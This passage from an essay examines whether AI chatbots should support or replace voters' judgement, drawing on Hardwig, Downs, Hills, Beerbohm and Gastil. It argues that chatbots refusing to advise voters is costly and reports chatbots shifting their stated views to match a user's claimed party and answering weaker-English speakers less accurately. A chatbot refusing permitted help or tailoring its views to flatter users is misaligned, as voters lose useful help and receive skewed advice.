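Answers from a narrow tool are also easier to check. A BallotBot user who doubts an answer can read the four or five pages it came from. BallotBot is still less transparent than a VAA, because a language model selects and words the content of its answers. The guide contains arguments written by each measure's supporters and opponents, and a careless summary could present one of their claims as fact.

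A tool built for voters can still give bad advice, as the Dutch voting aid did when it recommended parties that were not on the ballot. General chatbots can also be useful, given how well they did compared with web search. But voters can infer almost nothing from BallotBot's 89% accuracy about how accurate ChatGPT will be on a local race. BallotBot's quiz could not have detected omissions like those States United found in ChatGPT's lists of candidates.

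### Is forgotten help a failure?

Californians who vote by post can consult BallotBot while they fill in their ballots, so the accuracy of the answers at the time matters far more to them than the score on a later quiz. BallotBot did well by this standard, and its failure to outperform the guide a week later is a minor shortcoming.

Someone who reads about rent control in early October and votes in person in November needs to remember at least the conclusion. The British VAA experiment suggests that a simple conclusion can last, since about a third of the effect on how close people felt to their top match remained after the election. "This party is closest to you" is much easier to remember than the share of Californians who live under rent control.

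Lasting knowledge also helps voters recognise errors, just as people who had watched the relevant part of a video were harder to mislead about it. A voter who looks everything up each time has little protection if the next tool is worse than BallotBot.

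## Should AI support a voter's judgement or replace it?

A voter who looks everything up depends on whoever supplies the answers, which isn't always a mistake. Long before chatbots, philosophers and political scientists gave good reasons for believing things, and even voting, on someone else's word. Those reasons justify relying on a chatbot for many facts if its sources are good, but they are a much weaker justification for letting it decide what matters in an election. The hardest cases are voters who know little about politics, because they may lose the most if a chatbot refuses to advise them.

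### Why depending on others can be rational

Nobody can check everything they believe. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists some of his own beliefs for which he has no evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He argues that it can still be rational for a person, B, to accept a claim from another person, A, under this condition:

B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe the claim.

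In the school loan example, the resident has never seen the town's accounts but knows that the auditor has studied them. The resident therefore knows that the auditor is in a position to know the cost, but has no new evidence about the cost itself. Hardwig thinks this is enough to justify accepting the auditor's figure. An untrained resident who set that figure aside and calculated their own would probably get a worse one. Hardwig concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself".

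Hardwig limits his argument to claims for which evidence exists. He also says that the chain of people relying on each other has to end with someone who has that evidence, and that a person who can't find out who the experts are can't rationally defer to them.

A chatbot that takes the 90-dollar figure from the auditor's report meets these conditions fairly well. But the Washington Post found chatbots citing websites that also seemed to have used AI. A figure from such a website may not trace back to anyone who has looked at the accounts, and the voter can't tell it from the auditor's figure unless the chatbot names its source.

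The economist Anthony Downs explained why most voters don't look at the accounts themselves. According to Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, political information is worth acquiring only if it brings the voter more than it costs. In simplified form:

value of an informed vote = chance of casting the deciding vote × gain if the better party wins

If the better party's victory would be worth 10,000 dollars to a voter, and the chance of casting the deciding vote is one in a million, an informed vote is worth one cent. Downs concludes that ignorance of politics is usually rational in a large democracy, not a sign of apathy. He allows for exceptions, such as people who enjoy politics, expect a very close result or want to influence other voters.

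Downs points out that even free information takes time to absorb. By his logic, a chatbot that cuts an evening's research to five minutes won't get most people to study politics, because an expected benefit of one cent from a better-informed vote doesn't justify five minutes either. They may just ask the chatbot for a candidate's name, since that is the shortest useful answer.

A choice that is rational for each voter can be bad for all of them. Downs writes, in a book passage reproduced by DBx (2017) on the blog Cafe Hayek, that when everyone avoids the cost of information, the election "does not reflect the true consent of the governed". Voters' ignorance also gives power to persuaders, who supply only the facts that help their side.

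### When a shortcut deserves trust

Busy voters therefore need shortcuts. The political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins set out conditions for trusting one in *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998). The voter must believe that the adviser knows something useful and have a reason to expect honesty, such as shared interests. Without shared interests, it can help if the adviser faces a penalty for lying, if someone is likely to check the claim, or if the adviser visibly gives something up to make it. Lupia and McCubbins returned to the subject in *Democracy's Continuing Dilemma* (2019).

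A trade union's endorsement meets these conditions rather differently from a chatbot's recommendation:

| Condition | Union endorsing a candidate | Chatbot recommending one |
|---|---|---|
| Useful knowledge | Usually good on pay and working conditions | Often good on national issues, less reliable on local races |
| Shared interests | Members know what the union wants | The voter may not know what the operator wants |
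| Penalty for misleading | Members can leave or replace the leaders | Customers can leave, if they find out |
| Chance of a check | Rivals and reporters can see the endorsement | The answer is private, though outsiders can test samples |
| Visible cost | The union spends money and reputation | A long answer costs almost nothing |

If a friend spends a weekend reading about the candidates for judge, that effort is some evidence that their advice is sincere. But a chatbot can produce 20 detailed claims in seconds, so the number of claims is not evidence of care.

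In *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?*, Warren and Gastil (2015) likewise argue that a voter has to judge both an adviser's competence and its interests. They treat trusting someone as a judgement that people can make well or badly, so it is compatible with being an active citizen. Institutions can make that judgement easier, as medical licences do for patients and reviews of mechanics do for drivers. But Warren and Gastil found little or no such support for sources that condense political information for voters. Newspapers and non-profit groups have begun to provide some by testing chatbots, though nothing yet resembles a medical licence.

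### Values and moral advice

Hardwig's defence of dependence covers only claims with evidence behind them, and a vote usually involves more than that. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, discusses why it seems odd to settle a moral question on someone else's word. Someone wondering whether to eat meat can happily trust a friend about whether animals suffer. Trusting the friend's verdict that eating meat is wrong, without hearing any reasons, seems different. Applied to voting, the argument runs roughly like this:

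1. Most votes depend partly on values, such as whether protecting existing tenants matters more than building new homes.
2. A voter who accepts a value judgement without reasons doesn't understand why it is right, even if it is.
3. This understanding is worth having, because it lets the voter judge new cases and choose for the right reasons.
4. Voters should therefore make the value judgement themselves, with advice if they want it.

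Hills describes moral understanding as a set of abilities, including following an explanation, putting it into one's own words and applying it to a similar case. A voter who backs rent control only because a chatbot recommended it may not know how to vote when the next ballot has a measure on evictions, but one who knows why tenants' security matters can work out a position on both. People develop these abilities through practice and can't get them from a bare conclusion. But Hills doesn't object to advice that a person examines critically, so her argument doesn't count against a chatbot that gives reasons.

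The blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) offers a good reply. It accepts that understanding is better than knowing the right answer, but points out that this makes relying on others less than ideal rather than bad. Hills herself agrees that some people should do as they are told. She compares them to drinkers who can't stop at one glass of wine. A temperate person would have one glass, but it doesn't follow that these drinkers should try to.

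This reply justifies relying on a chatbot only if the chatbot is a reliable guide to values. Hills notes that there are no accredited moral experts, although it may not be so hard to find someone with the right experience and judgement for a particular question. A voter may trust a friend after watching them make good decisions for years. It is harder to trust a chatbot whose stated views shift when the user claims to be a Republican. And when a vote depends more on preference than morality, such as how much a resident would enjoy a new park, no one is better placed to judge than the resident.

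### Answering for a vote

A second reason for voters to keep the decision is that they share responsibility for what the winners do. The political theorist Eric Beerbohm makes this argument in *In Our Name*, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He accepts that a single vote almost never decides an election, but argues that each vote changes the final tally, which can affect whether a president claims a mandate. Citizens also support and benefit from the institutions that act in their name. He therefore considers them accessories when their government acts unjustly. Abstaining or choosing to remain ignorant doesn't free them from this responsibility.

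Beerbohm concludes that citizens have a duty to form some rough principles of justice and test them. Relying on cues alone doesn't fulfil this duty, and a chatbot's bare recommendation is a cue. But citizens needn't take part in formal deliberation, and reading arguments that challenge their views can be enough. A chatbot could help with that. In *What Is It Like to Be a Citizen?*, a chapter of the book, Beerbohm treats some reliance on shortcuts as unavoidable and looks for ones that respect a voter's moral obligations.

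The reviewer raises several difficulties. Voters can't foresee which wars or crises their representatives will face, and much of a representative's work happens out of sight. Concern about one's own complicity can also become self-absorbed. If a voter's own research would lead to a worse choice of judge than a good chatbot's advice, insisting on independent judgement might satisfy the voter's conscience at the expense of the people who appear before that judge.

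However, a voter can delegate and still be responsible. An investor who hires a manager remains answerable for choosing that manager and for the instructions they give. Similarly, Beerbohm's argument supports taking care over whom to trust and which values to ask them to apply, but it doesn't show that a voter must do all the work alone.

### One adviser, many votes

A chatbot could improve each voter's choice and still make the election as a whole less reliable. Suppose 1,001 people vote on a measure. They all want lower household costs and disagree only about whether the measure would bring them. If each person judges independently and has a 55% chance of being right, their mistakes largely cancel out, and the majority is right about 99.9% of the time. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem.

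Now some of them follow one chatbot, which is right 80% of the time.

| Voters who follow the chatbot | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9% |
| 50 (5%) | 98.6% |
| 100 (10%) | 87% |
| 200 (20%) | 80% |
| All | 80% |

Each voter who follows the chatbot is far more likely to be right than before, but when the chatbot is wrong, all its followers are wrong. Suppose 200 of 1,001 voters follow it and it is wrong. About 441 of the other 801 voters choose correctly and about 360 don't. The followers' 200 votes bring the wrong side to about 560, which is a majority.

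Real voters were never independent of one another, since they read the same newspapers and see the same advertisements. If a false leaflet had already misled most of a town, a chatbot that was right 80% of the time would be a great improvement. But rival parties usually pull their followers in opposite directions, so some of the errors cancel out. People who use different chatbots may not get the same protection, since models from three companies all favoured the Communists among Japan's left-wing parties.

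Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras are more optimistic in *Generative AI Voting* (2024). They studied AI assistants that vote on behalf of people who would otherwise abstain, and concluded that fair collective choice is resilient to the models' biases and inconsistencies. This is encouraging for systems designed to combine votes fairly, but less so for a single-winner race where thousands of voters have asked the same chatbot and may share its mistakes. Nobody seems to have measured such shared mistakes in a real election, so the size of the danger is unknown.

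### Private advice and unused skills

Scale also makes it more important that outsiders can challenge the advice. If a newspaper endorses a candidate for a false reason, the rival can see the endorsement and answer it, but a candidate may never learn that a chatbot has misrepresented them in thousands of private conversations.

No one expects friends who give voting advice in private to publish their methods, but a friend advises a handful of people, while a chatbot may advise millions. Downs observed that people who can influence other people's votes have more political power than their own vote gives them. The argument for openness doesn't require every answer to be public. A chatbot could meet much of the demand by showing which of the voter's priorities led to the result and giving a source for each claim about a candidate, so that someone who checks can see an error.

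Another worry is that voters who stop judging for themselves will get worse at it. If moral understanding comes from practice, as Hills argues, then a voter who lets a chatbot decide every ballot for 20 years may lose some of the ability to recognise bad advice. This is plausible, but there is little evidence from voters. BallotBot's users knew neither more nor less a week later than people who had read the official guide, but a week is too short to show a decline that might take decades. Many people also have little practice to lose. Someone who has always left the votes on judges blank doesn't get worse at assessing judges by asking a chatbot. Delegation can even help, because attention is scarce, as Warren and Gastil stress, and a voter who saves an hour on the county assessor can spend it on the school board.

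### The cost of refusing to advise

Most people already delegate their judgement when they vote for the party they have always supported, follow their union or copy a well-informed friend. Downs thought it could be rational to choose a party by its general ideology instead of comparing policies one by one. If this is acceptable, it is hard to see why following a chatbot should be wrong in itself. This objection defeats any blanket rule against delegation, but it doesn't show that a chatbot is a good delegate. A voter who follows a union at least knows whose side the advice comes from, while a chatbot's user may not.

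*Can Voters Trust Each Other?* (Gastil, 2022) reviews research on "correct voting", meaning votes that match the voter's own values. It reports that better information reduces mistaken votes and later regret, and helps the least knowledgeable voters most. In the German study with simulated recommendations, congruence likewise rose most among people with little interest in politics. A chatbot that made everyone reflect for 20 minutes before giving useful information would probably lose these people, who may have the most to gain, and keep only the keenest voters.

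Refusing to answer doesn't make such voters think for themselves either. They may turn to a partisan leaflet, a chatbot that will answer, or nothing at all. Hardwig argues that even a lesser expert's opinion is better than a layperson's, which suggests that imperfect advice can be worth having. But it can also do harm. In the experiments on over-reliance, people often accepted wrong answers they would have avoided without AI.

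These objections are strong enough that a chatbot should sometimes name a candidate. It can do this without replacing the voter's judgement, for example by saying "Given that you care most about rents and least about road tolls, this candidate is closest, for these reasons." Unlike "Vote for this candidate", this answer leaves the voter to decide what matters and shows how different priorities could change the result.

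### Four voters

A voter may want only facts, such as when the tax rise for the school loan would begin. Hardwig's argument applies almost perfectly here, and the arguments about values and responsibility give the chatbot no reason to withhold the answer. It should answer and link to the auditor's report. Questions about a candidate's record need more care, because the chatbot has to choose which votes to mention.

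Another voter states some values and asks for the best match, as Robert Siebelink did with 61 candidates for governor. This voter delegates the research and the comparison but keeps the choice of values. But people's values are often vague or in conflict. Gastil gives the example of someone who wants long mandatory prison sentences but hates any growth in public spending. A chatbot that settled this conflict without saying so would be making a political choice for the voter. It should explain that the two aims clash, estimate what the sentences would cost and ask which aim matters more. It should also tell the voter when the result could easily change. In the earlier VAA example, party B wins only because of road tolls, and a voter who hardly drives would want to know that.

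A third voter says "just tell me". Downs would understand this person completely. But a chatbot that knows nothing about the voter's aims has no evidence about which candidate suits them, so there is nothing here for Hardwig's kind of deference to work on. The recommendation could rest only on the model's own leaning or on a stereotype of the user. One or two short questions would usually fix this, for instance whether the voter cares more about lower taxes or better schools. If the voter won't answer even those, the chatbot can point to endorsements by groups the voter already trusts, or mention that it is fine to leave a contest blank. (Beerbohm might not agree that it is fine.)

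The fourth voter can't read the ballot without help, perhaps because of blindness, weak English or difficulty with long sentences. Reading it aloud, translating it or putting it into plain words lets this person use their own judgement. Nothing is wrong with that judgement, so Hills's allowance for people who reason badly doesn't apply. A refusal would do more harm here than in any of the other cases. So would an error, because the voter may be unable to check the chatbot's version against the original. This is troubling because leading models have given less accurate answers to people with weaker English. A chatbot should translate the measure in full before summarising it, and keep any advice clearly separate from the text of the ballot.

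### What support looks like

A supportive tool would ask about the voter's priorities before showing any candidates, so that its first suggestion didn't shape them. It would then show its reasons and sources, and give the best case for each option. *CivicChats* describes an AI tool of the same name for discussing ballot measures, which has several of these features. One mode presents strong arguments against the user's position. Another asks which values lie behind the user's reaction and what would change their mind. Users can record "yes", "no" or "undecided" and revise their answer as they go.

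A chatbot that tells every user why they might be wrong persuades more fairly than one that hides its aim, because the user has chosen to be challenged. It still needs to put equal effort into both sides. If it argues well against the school loan and poorly for it, supporters of the loan will change their minds more often than opponents, even though both chose the same option.

Gastil's Personal Voting Guide gives voters more control over the source of the arguments. He modelled it on the Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review, in which 20 to 24 randomly selected citizens studied a ballot measure for four or five days and wrote one page for the official voter guide. Experiments found that the page increased voters' knowledge. But each panel cost about 75,000 dollars, and as of 2022 Oregon had held no official panel since 2016. Gastil wants to produce something similar online, written by registered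 voters instead of AI, in four stages:

1. Civic groups, parties, media and public bodies post statements about the measure.
2. Voters, working within their own party or as independents, pick out the key facts and rate them for accuracy and importance. Fact-checkers such as librarians review the leading claims, and members of the other parties rate how credible they are.
3. The same groups choose the strongest arguments for and against the measure. Each party's members write both, whatever the party's official position.
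4. The organiser publishes the guides, and anyone can read them without registering.

Readers can choose one party's guide, the independents' guide or a version based on the shared judgement of all the groups, with weights that readers can adjust. They can start with a short summary or the full text and see how each party rated every claim. *Designing a personal voting guide* (2025), the published version of the proposal, emphasises that people can customise the guide to fit their values, their view of different sources and their tolerance for complexity.

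The design addresses several arguments against delegation. A Democrat who wants a shortcut can read the Democrats' guide, knowing where it comes from, and still see that Republicans found one of its claims unconvincing. Anyone can trace how a claim got into a guide, and because different groups write different guides, a single mistake is less likely to reach everyone.

The main weakness of Gastil's guide is the effort it would require from voters. About two million people voted in Washington State in 2010, but an earlier website there with similar aims, the Living Voters Guide, attracted only a little over 6,000 people who stayed for a few minutes, and only 477 people created accounts. Encouragingly, 42% of the users who compiled a personal list of arguments included at least one on each side, but these were probably unusually keen voters. Gastil admits that his guide would need stable funding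 and wide publicity, and that earlier projects often closed when their grants ran out.

AI could do some of the work, for example by merging duplicate claims or adapting a finished guide to a reader who wants only three sentences. It could also be used to replace the citizens. In Lane County, Oregon, Clay Shentrup submitted an argument by an AI-simulated citizen jury on a measure called the Watersheds Bill of Rights. Lookout Eugene-Springfield, a local news site, quotes him as wanting to show voters that the issue has several sides. A simulated jury is cheap and may well produce a useful summary. But it includes no citizens, and Warren and Gastil argue that people can trust a citizens' panel because ordinary members of the public have spent days learning and deliberating.
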